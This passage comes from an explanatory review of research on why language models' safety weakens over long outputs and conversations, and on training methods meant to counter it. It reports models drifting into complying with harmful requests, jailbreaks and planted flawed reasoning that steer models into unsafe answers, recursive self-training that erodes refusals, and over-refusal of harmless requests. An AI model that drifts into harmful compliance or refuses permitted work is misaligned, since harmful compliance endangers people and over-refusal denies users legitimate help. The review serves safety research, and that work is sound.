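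They then selected 32 prompts where the outcome depended almost entirely on the trace, and restarted two of the models after each sentence. In a Llama model distilled from R1, the first sentence often fixed the outcome, and openings with almost the same meaning could lead consistently to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B the outcome settled more gradually. That is consistent with a slower influence of the model's own text, though the outcome can settle gradually on refusal as easily as on compliance.

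For most prompts, much of the outcome may be settled before the thinking trace begins. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a classifier on the hidden state at the trace's first token in four open-weight models. Its balanced accuracy at predicting whether the final answer would be a refusal was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The token itself predicted almost nothing. The information appeared near the end of the prompt, so it can't have come from the model's own text.

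They also cut traces short at various points and sampled eight answers from each. If a share q of those answers are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

4q(1 − q),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After the first fifth of a trace, the average was already below 0.2. A split of 95% to 5% would give 0.19.

This measure can miss a complete change in the answers. Those sampled at 20% of the trace could all be refusals and those sampled at the end could all be compliant, and disagreement would be low at both points. Ri and colleagues have better evidence from individual sentences. They looked for places where the text of a trace switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, and sampled 100 answers from before and after each switch. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no significant difference to the refusal rate. The rest nearly always moved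 the answers in the same direction as the text.

### Does more thinking make a model safer?

Ri and colleagues compared the same models with thinking on and off, using thousands of harmful prompts and harmless ones that models tend to refuse by mistake. Thinking changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved on both kinds. Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 and Phi-4 generally became more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B became more inclined to refuse. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point didn't help either.

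When Yin and colleagues cut off the R1-distilled models' reasoning traces and made them answer at once, the models refused harmful requests more often. The models' refusal score stayed high until the trace closed, so the extra text seems to reduce refusals through what happens at that final step rather than through gradual drift.

All these safety experiments used open-weight models, mostly of moderate size, partly because outsiders usually can't inspect or cut the traces of closed ones. Ri and colleagues caution that much larger models may behave differently. Fu and colleagues tested several frontier models, but lengthened the supplied context, not the reasoning. GPT-5's small losses in *Contextual Drag* suggest that stronger models cope better with bad text, but those losses were on maths problems, where a model can check its work against the question.

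One result from long conversations suggests that thinking before answering is not enough to keep a model's replies safe. GPT-OSS-20B writes a reasoning trace before each reply and was trained to reason about safety policies in it, but its replies still became much less safe over Salmani and Lewis's conversations. Pressure from the simulated user may explain more of that decline than the model's own earlier replies do.

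## Does training on the model's own outputs remove the drift?

If a model drifts because its training never included prefixes with its own mistakes, training it on such prefixes should help. Researchers have tried this since 2015. It is hard to decide what the model should learn to write next, because these prefixes appear in no reference text.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues' scheduled sampling mixes the model's own tokens into the reference text during training:

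1. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the prefix so far. The loss rewards it for giving a high probability to the reference token at that position.
2. A coin flip decides which token joins the prefix. With probability ε it is the reference token, and otherwise it is one that the model predicted.
3. ε starts near 1, which is teacher forcing, and falls during training. One schedule is ε = k/(k + exp(i/k)), where i is the number of training steps so far. With k = 1,000, ε starts at 0.999 and reaches 0.5 after about 6,900 steps.

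In image captioning, mixing the model's own tokens into its training text raised a score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6, and the method helped win a 2015 captioning competition. Feeding the model only its own tokens from the start lowered the score to 11.2, because the model struggled to learn the task. Replacing reference tokens with random words instead gave a score of 29.2, so part of the benefit came from training on disturbed text of any kind, not from practice on the model's own mistakes.

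Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, found that after the model's token has changed the prefix, the loss still uses the next token of the original reference text as its target, though that token may no longer fit.

Suppose half of the reference texts read "No, sorry" and half read "Sure, first". If the model supplies the first word, the reference's second word is "sorry" half the time, whichever first word the model chose. The loss therefore teaches the model to follow "Sure" with "sorry" half the time. In general, once the model predicts the first word correctly, its best prediction for the second is

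ε · P(second word | first word) + (1 − ε) · P(second word).

With ε = 0.5, the probability of "first" after "Sure" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although it is 1 in the reference texts. As ε approaches zero, the model learns to ignore its prefix and predict only which words are common at each position.

Huszár accepts that such a model may recover from mistakes more easily. It would not condition on its own text, but it would also be unable to write a coherent sentence. This result assumes unlimited training data, and Huszár guesses that scheduled sampling worked in practice partly because training stopped before the model reached that point.

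### Asking an expert about the learner's mistakes

DAgger, the imitation-learning method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2010, avoids this problem by getting new targets. The learner acts, and an expert says what to do in each situation the learner reaches. The method adds these answers to the training data, retrains the learner on all the data collected so far, and repeats the cycle. In the racing game, when the learner drives onto the grass, the expert shows how to steer back.

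For text, the expert would read the model's flawed draft and supply the right next token at each point. If the model had begun its reply to a harmful request with "Sure", the right next token might be "but". People can't do this for every token of thousands of drafts, but another language model can.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. A student model writes a response, and a teacher model reads the same prefix at every position and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A common form of the loss is

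L = E over x, y ~ p_student(· | x) of Σ_t KL( p_student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_teacher(· | x, y_<t) ),

where E denotes an average, x is the prompt, y is a response sampled from the student and y_<t is the part of it before position t. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes y instead.

Suppose the student has begun a harmful answer and gives a probability of 0.8 to continuing and 0.2 to refusing, while the teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at that position is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If training lowers the student's probability of continuing from 0.8 to 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.15.

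Unlike scheduled sampling, this method gives the student a target that depends on the actual prefix, so it doesn't teach the student to ignore what it has written. Standard training uses the forward KL divergence, which penalises a model for giving low probability to anything that appears in the reference text. This can lead the model to spread probability over text that nobody would write. The method here uses the reverse KL divergence, which penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher gives low probability. Huszár considered the reverse direction ideal for generating text but impractical, because it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes. Using the teacher's probabilities instead makes it practical, as long as the teacher's predictions are good on the student's text.

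### Reinforcement learning is on-policy too

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model also writes its own training responses. The main difference is the feedback, which is usually one score for the whole response. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* that such a score gives little information about where a response went wrong.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) says that almost all modern training pipelines include a stage that optimises for preferred responses. Some versions use fixed pairs of responses from other sources, but many use fresh samples from the model. "Teacher-forced" therefore fairly describes pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but not all of a current assistant's training.

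GPT-OSS-20B had some training on its own text but still declined in Salmani and Lewis's conversations. However, its training rollouts may rarely have resembled a long conversation that had gone wrong.

### Teaching a written policy

Two safety studies from 2026 compare on-policy training with alternatives. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), Wu, Fang and colleagues used self-distillation. The student and teacher started as the same model, but only the teacher had a written safety policy in its context along with the request. The student learned to respond as though the policy were in its context too.

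Another model wrote harmful requests that would violate the policy. To choose the most useful ones, the researchers sampled a response from the student and one from the teacher, then calculated

s(x) = average log-probability of the student's response − average log-probability of the teacher's response.

The score uses the student's average per-token probability for each response. A high score means the student assigns a much higher probability to its own response than to the one guided by the policy, so it has more to learn from that request.

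These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent. The first column averages four tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and the second gives the share of harmless but alarming-looking requests that the model fully answered:

| Training | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests answered | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 94.4 | 53.4 |
| None, but policy in the prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 54.2 |
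| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.0 | 81.6 | 40.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with the policy | 7.5 | 82.0 | 52.4 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 54.2 |

PolicyAlign made the model only about one point safer than supervised fine-tuning, which is off-policy. Its larger advantage was in keeping the model useful. Two other models showed the same pattern. If the main obstacle to safety had been that the models weren't trained on their own text, we might expect a bigger difference in safety.

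The choice of requests also mattered. With randomly chosen requests, PolicyAlign's method blocked 74% of attacks in one jailbreak test, compared with 88% when it used the scores to choose them. Supervised fine-tuning blocked 86% in the same test, so the source of the prefixes alone can't explain PolicyAlign's lead.

These tests provide little evidence about drift. Wu and colleagues trained on responses of up to 512 tokens, tested single replies of up to 1,024 tokens, and gave each reply one safety label. If exposure bias causes drift, on-policy training should help most at late positions. To check this, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same teacher, prompts and loss, changing only the source of the responses, and then compare their drift curves S(t) over long outputs.

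On-policy training can also make a model look safer by making it say less. Wen and colleagues gave a teacher model a set of safety principles and distilled it into Qwen3-VL-4B, a model for images and text. The student beat the original model in 64.5% of comparisons on safety but only 25% on helpfulness. The principles had already made the teacher's answers shorter and more cautious, and the reverse KL divergence exaggerated this, because it rewards the student for concentrating on the teacher's most likely responses. A model trained with reinforcement learning scored 63.8% on safety and 50.7% on helpfulness. On another test, it complied with only 52% of safe requests, compared with 95% for the original model.

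A shorter answer has less room for drift, so researchers who compare drift curves need to check that both models' responses are equally long and useful.

### Transferring safety from pretraining

In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy distillation more directly. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had rewritten unsafe documents in its pretraining data as safer text, refusals or educational articles. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, had ordinary pretraining.

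Safety training often weakens when developers later train a model on something else. To test for this, the researchers trained each model on grade-school maths for one pass through the data. These are the average shares of harmful requests that succeeded on four tests:

| Model | Before maths training | After maths training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Student, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
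| Student, off-policy distillation | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Student, on-policy, but teacher without safety pretraining | 1.8% | 15.8% |

On-policy training made the student's safety much more durable than off-policy training did, but only with the safety-pretrained teacher. With the other teacher, on-policy training was no better. The teacher's pretraining evidently matters as much as whether the student trains on its own outputs.

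The on-policy student did better possibly because the teacher could correct harmful text that the teacher would never have written itself. At positions where the original student tended to write harmful words, on-policy training reduced their probability far more than off-policy training did. But the two methods also used opposite directions of the KL divergence, which may account for some of the difference.

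Before the maths training, the two distilled students were almost equally safe. The experiment therefore shows that on-policy distillation can protect safety against later changes to the weights, but not that it makes safety last longer within a response or conversation. When harmful examples made up 20% or more of the later training data, the on-policy student lost its advantage over ordinary safety training.

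### When the teacher reads the unsafe prefix too

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher can provide a good training signal for any prefix the student writes. But the teacher is also a language model that conditions on that prefix. If the student has written 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the teacher may predict more of the same answer instead of a refusal or correction.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, measured this problem in thinking models. The teacher was a fixed copy of the student from before training, with an added instruction saying that the request was harmful and that it must refuse. At a chosen point in the student's output, the teacher took over and wrote the rest. The teacher rescue rate is the share of the resulting texts that a judge labels safe:

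TRR(t) = E over harmful x, y_≤t ~ student, y_>t ~ teacher of J(x, y).

Here y_≤t is the student's first t tokens, y_>t is the teacher's continuation, and J is 1 if the combined text is safe and 0 otherwise.

Early in training, the rescue rate fell steeply as the student's part grew longer, and it was below 0.75 at both 256 and 1,024 tokens. By training step 50, the student's text had improved enough for the rate to reach 0.75 at 1,024 tokens. By step 200, the rate was higher than when the teacher wrote the whole response.

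The initial fall suggests strong self-conditioning. The teacher started with the same weights as the student and had an explicit instruction to refuse, yet a longer prefix from the student made a safe result less likely. Liu and colleagues also had the student continue from the teacher's safe text, and its continuations were safe more often when that text was longer.

The rescue rate is hard to interpret, however, for three reasons. The judge labels the whole text, so if the student has already given dangerous details, even a perfect refusal afterwards may not count as a rescue. The prefix's length and content also change together, so the rate can't separate their effects. And the rate includes responses that would have been safe without the teacher. Suppose the student alone responds safely 54% of the time and the teacher never makes a safe response unsafe. A rescue rate of 0.75 would then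 mean that the teacher makes safe (0.75 − 0.54)/0.46, or about 46%, of the responses that would otherwise be unsafe.

### Shorter rollouts

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to stop the student's rollouts before the teacher becomes unreliable. Every 50 training steps, they measured the rescue rate at 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens and set the maximum length to

L = max{ l ∈ {128, 256, 1,024} : TRR(l) ≥ 0.75 },

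or to 128 if no length qualified. Training therefore began with rollouts of 128 tokens and moved to 1,024 at step 50.

They also trained on only about seven tokens per response. Much of the divergence between teacher and student was stylistic, such as "approach" versus "handle", so they used a filter that kept mainly the positions where the teacher's predictions shifted towards caution, for instance where the student's most likely next word was "Then" and the teacher's was "But".

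These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, with safety averaged over four tests:

| Training | Safe responses | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8 |
| Ordinary on-policy self-distillation | 83.5% | 6.8% | 60.5 |
| With shorter rollouts | 86.1% | 6.8% | 60.5 |
| With token filter | 89.2% | 7.4% | 61.2 |
| With both (EOPSA) | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7 |

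Shorter rollouts improved safety by two or three points and roughly halved the time spent generating text. The token filter improved safety more. In the largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, the full method raised safe responses from 74.0% to 99.7%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 7.4%.

The evidence that long rollouts do harm is less clear. Without the token filter, fixed limits gave these results:

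| Maximum rollout length | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 80.3% |
| 64 tokens | 83.3% |
| 128 tokens | 84.2% |
| 512 tokens | 85.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 82.8% |
| 4,096 tokens | 83.5% |
| Adjusted during training | 86.1% |

Raising the limit beyond 64 tokens made little difference. Each test has only a few hundred prompts, so gaps of one or two points could be due to chance. A limit of 32 tokens produced about 82% of the improvement that the adjusted limit did. This fits the shallow-training account, since the beginning of the output largely determined whether the rest was safe, although here the beginning was part of a reasoning trace rather than the answer.

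EOPSA also shows a weakness in using on-policy training to remove drift. The teacher's guidance is worst after a long stretch of bad text, which is where the student needs it most. Ending the student's outputs early avoids the bad guidance but gives the student no practice at continuing from such text. The length limit can rise as the student improves, but by then the student rarely writes bad text, so it still gets little practice at recovering from it.

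*Backtracking When It Strays* reports a similar problem in maths and calls it "reversed exposure bias". As the text got longer, the teacher's predictions on the student's reasoning moved further from the teacher's predictions on its own reasoning. The proposed method lets the student write until the teacher assigns too low a probability to one of its steps, then goes back to the last sound step and has the teacher write a correction from there. This raised reasoning scores by about 3% on average. The final training text includes the student's mistake before the correction, so the method resembles training from deliberately bad prefixes.

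### Can repeated self-training make a model less safe?

Training on a model's own output creates a second feedback loop. Within a conversation, the model's earlier text affects its later text, but the weights stay fixed, so the influence ends when a new chat starts. Training on that text changes the weights, so the effect carries over into every new chat. A model could become less safe from one round of training to the next even if it doesn't become less safe over the course of each response.

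Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, produced this kind of decline using harmless cues. They started with 20 harmful requests that Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B answered safely. The teacher was the current model with a short cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", added to its context. The student learned to match the teacher without seeing the cue, and the updated student became the next teacher.

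On a separate test of 440 harmful requests, off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4. On-policy training raised compliance less, but still to between 47% and 57%. With the cue about owls, on-policy training raised it to 73% in Qwen3. A control cue, "Do not help with my request", did not have this effect.

Praise from a simulated user had a similar effect. The user accepted refusals and did not pressure the model to comply, but compliance in Qwen3 still rose to as much as 55% with on-policy training and 64% with off-policy training.

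Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that each round slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens and that later rounds amplify the change. The divergence from the original model was concentrated at the start of responses. If a cue multiplied the odds of opening with "Sure" by 1.2, and each round of training made that change permanent, an opening with an initial probability of 0.001 would reach a probability of one half after about 38 rounds. The real process must be less regular, because the cues did not raise compliance when the researchers first added them to the original models' prompts.

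The reported figures are close to a worst case because the researchers chose the training stage at which the models complied most with harmful requests, excluding models that often produced nonsense. Randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause the decline, but harmless prompts the researchers selected for their predicted effect did.

Roe and colleagues found much less amplification. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism, and then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' output. In supervised training on chat responses, the trait usually persisted or faded. In one setup, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but nearly vanished when it had learned from 26. When the models wrote documents instead of chat responses, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs, with growth defined as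 a gain of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth round or later. Growth usually made the text less coherent, and some models eventually wrote little but emojis.

The results differed when models were trained to prefer their latest responses over the original model's. The trait often grew steadily when each round continued from the previous round's weights, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original weights.

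One explanation fits both studies. When a model trains on ordinary samples of its own text, the average gradient is zero:

E over y ~ p_θ of ∇_θ log p_θ(y) = 0.

Training a model on its own outputs does not by itself push it in a particular direction, although chance can still move it. A new model that copies its predecessor perfectly will have the trait to the same degree, and an imperfect copy will often have less of it. A cue or a preference for newer responses does push the model in a direction, and repeated pushes can add up if the weights carry over.

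Repeated self-training can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it, and either change can reduce other abilities. In a test without shorter rollouts or the token filter, Liu and colleagues replaced the teacher with the latest student every 100 steps instead of keeping it fixed, and they kept the instruction to refuse harmful requests. Safe responses rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but the reasoning score fell from 60.5 to 55.4.

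## Does training on bad beginnings teach recovery?

On-policy training gives a fairly safe model little practice at recovery, because the model seldom writes a bad beginning. If it begins to comply with a harmful request in 0.5% of its training responses, and turns back to a refusal in one in ten of those, only one response in 2,000 would contain a recovery for reinforcement learning to reward. At that 0.5% rate, if the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, about 92% of the prompts would produce no bad beginnings.

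Several groups therefore insert flawed text at the start of the model's output, let the model continue from there, and reward it if the output ends well.

### Borrowed reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first measured how much the beginning of a reasoning trace matters. They took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning about each of 313 harmful requests and had other models continue from there. GPT-4o judged only the final response, so harmful content in the borrowed words couldn't lower the score by itself. These are the percentages of safe responses (the first five models are distilled from R1):

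| Model | No borrowed reasoning | Start from Qwen 1.5B | Start from Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama 8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

Reasoning from Qwen 1.5B, the least safe of the five distilled models, lowered the other four models' safety scores by 36.4% on average. Reasoning from Qwen 32B, the safest, raised the scores of the other four by 91.7%. Both figures average relative changes, and Qwen 1.5B's very low starting score inflates the second. In percentage points, the effects are about equal, a fall of 21 and a rise of 20.

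When Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 32B continued their own reasoning, their scores changed by about two points or less, so restarting a model partway through does little harm in itself. Exposure bias doesn't explain the rest of the table well, because the smaller models became safer when they continued from Qwen 32B's reasoning, which they hadn't written. Each model's score moved towards the score of the model that wrote the beginning. Even Qwen3-4B, the safest on its own, got worse when it continued from Qwen 32B. The inference account predicts this pattern, and the shallow-training account also fits it.

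### Rewarding a good ending

Peng and colleagues turned this sensitivity into a training method called RECAP:

1. For a harmful request, the planted reasoning comes from a model with weak safety training and leans towards helping. For a harmless request that looks alarming, it comes from an overcautious model and leans towards refusing. Maths problems get no planted reasoning.
2. Half of the safety-related prompts get such a beginning, 500 words long. The others start normally.
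3. The model writes the rest of the reasoning and an answer, 16 times per prompt. Other models score only the final answer, for safety or for helpfulness.
4. Training makes the tokens of above-average responses more probable and those of below-average responses less probable. It applies only to tokens after the planted text.

The weight of response i in the last step is its advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

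where Rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all responses to the same prompt. If one of four responses recovers and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the advantages are +1.73 for the recovery and −0.58 for each of the others.

Training on both kinds of flawed reasoning stops the model from earning high rewards by refusing everything. Including prompts with normal beginnings also stops it from earning them by always reversing the position taken in the reasoning so far.

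Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with plain reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 prompts. The first four rows give the percentage of safe responses, and the last two the percentage of helpful ones:

| Test | Llama 8B, plain | Llama 8B, RECAP | Qwen 14B, plain | Qwen 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Harmful requests, flawed reasoning planted | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
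| Jailbreaks, WildJailbreak | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Jailbreaks, Fortress | 68.9 | 86.8 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Harmless requests, XSTest | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Harmless requests, Fortress | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 97.6 |

They summarise this as gains over plain reinforcement learning of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on helpfulness. Nearly all of the 12.3% comes from the test with planted reasoning, which closely resembles the training. The jailbreak gain, about 15 percentage points, is more informative because those tests had no planted reasoning. Maths scores stayed level or rose slightly.

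### How much bad text, and how long?

In further tests with Llama 8B, Peng and colleagues added flawed reasoning to between 25% and 100% of the harmful prompts. As this share increased, safety rose and then fell, and helpfulness dropped at the higher shares. They suggest that a model that is always given a beginning never learns to start safely on its own.

Similarly, safety generally improved as the planted text grew from 100 to 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined. The source of the planted text mattered most. When the planted reasoning was safe, the model ended up less safe than after plain reinforcement learning, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning.

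A model might also learn to detect where the planted text ends, which wouldn't help it catch its own mistakes. Peng and colleagues located where the trained model first questioned its reasoning. In 69% of cases, this came after the first quarter of the text it wrote itself, so the model wasn't just reacting to the end of the planted text. On jailbreaks with no planted text, it questioned its reasoning in 74.2% of cases, while a model trained with plain reinforcement learning did so in 43.9%.

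Even when the experimenters put the flawed reasoning back after each recovery, 97.4% of the RECAP model's responses were still safe after three rounds, compared with 69.7% for plain reinforcement learning. In another test, they replaced the whole reasoning trace with flawed reasoning, so the model wrote only the answer. Llama 8B answered safely in 98.1% of cases, and Qwen 14B in 96.5%. RECAP must therefore have taught the models to answer safely despite bad reasoning, as well as to correct it.

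### Noticing a mistake and correcting it

In an earlier study, *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on computer-generated maths problems with mistakes added to the solutions. At some steps, the solution named a quantity that the model couldn't yet calculate, then showed a marker meaning "go back" before giving the correct step. With a 50% chance of a mistake being inserted at each step, accuracy on the hardest problems in one set rose from 78% to 94%. The amount of training text stayed the same, so these models trained on fewer problems.

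Such training mostly didn't teach the models to make the mistakes themselves. With a 20% chance of an insertion, the trained models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, and skipping the wrong steps in the loss made little difference. Correct steps were still the most common continuation, so a model that favours probable text kept writing them.

Models that had seen only correct solutions could already detect this kind of mistake. After a small adjustment, their hidden states could be used to tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. But when Ye and colleagues used this signal to discard bad steps and sample new ones, the models' accuracy rose only from 78% to about 80%. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on the corrected mistakes didn't teach the models to correct themselves either. Fine-tuning all the weights did, but it took about as much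 training as pretraining.

*Any-Depth Alignment* found a similar gap between recognising harm and stopping. Correction should be easier in that case because a refusal needs no new calculation, which may be why RECAP could teach recovery after pretraining.

### Deleting the unsafe text

A model can also learn to discard what it has written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a reset marker to two models' vocabularies. When a model writes the marker, the software shows the user only the text after it.

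Supervised training gave the model a harmful prompt and part of an unsafe response, and taught it to continue with the marker and a safe answer. The loss excluded the unsafe part, so the model didn't learn to write it. A second stage used DPO to favour resets from unsafe text to a safe answer and discourage the reverse. Unsafe responses fell from 5.3% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.6% to 6.1% for Gemma-2-2B.

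The Llama model used the marker in 49.9% of its responses to the safety tests, but a version trained without it gave unsafe responses only about 5% of the time. Most resets therefore didn't prevent a harmful response, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes reset after safe text. The resets did account for part of the safety improvement, since making the marker very improbable doubled the unsafe rate to about 3%, which is still below the original 5.3%.

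The discarded text stays in the model's context, but what the model writes after a reset is almost always safe. A model that has learned to start again after writing unsafe text does not necessarily produce more of it.

Starting again is wasteful when a long, mostly harmless answer contains one bad sentence. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) instead taught models to return to a safer point partway through the answer, and they report a large drop in toxic language. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete. In that paper's tests, a model trained on data made by BSAFE's procedure answered ordinary chat prompts significantly worse than a standard model. The newer method builds its examples from complete safe answers, so the developers know where the model should return to and what it should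 write next.

### A correction without training

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeThink, a system that leaves the reasoning model's weights unchanged. A separate safety model scores each reasoning step. If a step scores too low, SafeThink rejects it, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the reasoning model write the step again.

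Across six models that reason about images and text, the average jailbreak success rate fell from 44.0% to 5.3%, while reasoning accuracy stayed at about 63.5%. Intervening in only the first one to three steps was usually enough.

Sampling again without the inserted words seldom worked. For three of the models, even the safest of 20 new steps generally stayed below the threshold. Resampling also did little for Ye and colleagues' maths models. With the inserted words, two samples could be enough. The phrase "Wait, think again" also failed, although in Tsui's experiments "Wait" alone often made a model correct its arithmetic. These models may therefore readily check their work, but not for harm.

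A model can therefore sometimes recover without changes to its weights. But this evidence comes from single responses to jailbreaks, where the reasoning was unsafe almost from the start.

### Why a cure doesn't identify the cause

All three accounts of self-conditioning predict that training on bad beginnings will help, so its success is only weak evidence for one over another. On the exposure-bias account, the training supplies prefixes that were missing from the training data. On the inference account, it teaches the model that a speaker who has made a concession may still refuse. On the shallow-training account, it extends safety training beyond the opening.

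Recovery training could also reduce drift that has nothing to do with the model's own words. Let a be the chance that an unsafe reply follows a safe one, and b the chance that a safe reply follows an unsafe one. If both stay constant and the first reply is safe, the share of safe replies t replies later is

S(t) = b/(a + b) + a/(a + b) × (1 − a − b)ᵗ.

With a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, 48% of replies are safe after 50 further replies. If training raises b to 0.1, 83% are. The value of a is still 0.02, and a persistent user or a long context could account for all of it.

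RECAP may work for a reason unrelated to recovery. Its learning algorithm discards a prompt if all 16 responses are good, because there is no difference between them to learn from. After some training, most plain harmful requests probably fall into this group. A flawed beginning makes some responses fail, so the model can learn from the prompt again. This would also explain why safe beginnings did worse than none, since they make the task easier. Researchers could test this by training a second model on prompts that are equally difficult but contain no planted text.

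Another result is weak evidence against exposure bias. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with flawed reasoning from either a Qwen model or a much smaller Llama model. Qwen3-4B then responded safely to 90.7% of WildJailbreak's prompts when trained with the Qwen reasoning and 89.9% when trained with the Llama reasoning, compared with 80.7% after plain reinforcement learning. If the benefit came from making the model familiar with its own kind of bad text, the Qwen reasoning should have had a clearer advantage.

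### From planted errors to the model's own

Nam and colleagues tested whether training on planted errors also helps with errors the model makes itself. During training, they put wrong answers into the context of multiple-choice questions and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. They then compared this method with plain reinforcement learning on questions with wrong answers in the context. Averaged over three small models and several tests, accuracy was 43% higher when the errors were in the assistant's earlier replies and 60% higher when they came from the user. The gains were very uneven: with errors in its earlier replies, Gemma-2-2B went from 0% to 57% on a test about people's motives, while Qwen3-4B didn't improve on average on the logic and science tests.

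The models then answered the same question up to three times, with only their own earlier answers in the context. In five of six comparisons, accuracy after three attempts was at most two points higher than with plain reinforcement learning. In the sixth, it was eight points higher.

Nam and colleagues explain that ignoring a planted error restores an ability the model already had, whereas a model's own error often means that it can't solve the problem. Lack of ability may matter less for safety, because a model that refuses a request in a fresh chat is already able to refuse it, even if it no longer does so fifty replies later.

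*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own failures. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flags the point where the model's reasoning becomes unsafe. The method stores the text up to that point and starts later training from it. As the model changes, new failures replace the oldest ones.

They compared this with their own runs of RECAP and plain reinforcement learning. The last two columns come from a test in which ready-made reasoning slides gradually from harmless steps towards helping with a harmful request. All figures are percentages of safe responses:

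| Training | Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | Qwen 7B, gradual slide | Llama 8B, gradual slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 82.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| RECAP | 80.2 | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| Self-ReSET | 95.1 | 23.5 | 37.0 |

RECAP gave no benefit on Qwen3-8B, although Peng and colleagues measured a gain of about ten points on the smaller Qwen3-4B. The two groups used different training prompts and rewards, and researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. The type of reward probably isn't the whole explanation, because RECAP still helped Llama 8B when Peng and colleagues used a pass-or-fail reward like the one in *Self-ReSET*.

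Self-ReSET's advantage over RECAP fits the exposure-bias account, but the methods differ in several ways that could each contribute to it. Self-ReSET's stored beginnings come from the model itself, are updated as the model improves, and end at the first sign of trouble, while RECAP uses a fixed set of 500-word beginnings from another model.

The gradual slide is the closest of these tests to slow drift, and the trained models did poorly on it. RECAP's near-perfect recovery from plainly flawed reasoning hardly carried over to this test, and even Self-ReSET left most responses unsafe. However, the slide is a deliberate attack, so it may be harder to resist than unintended drift. It also takes place within one reasoning trace rather than over many replies.

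The main safety tests of RECAP and Self-ReSET use single requests, so they don't show whether either method would slow the decline in safety that Salmani and Lewis measured over fifty-one replies. Researchers could run the same conversations with a model before and after recovery training and compare how quickly safety falls. Self-ReSET might have particular trouble with slow drift because it learns only from text that its monitor flags. If each reply is only slightly laxer than the one before, the monitor may not flag anything until the model has drifted a long way.
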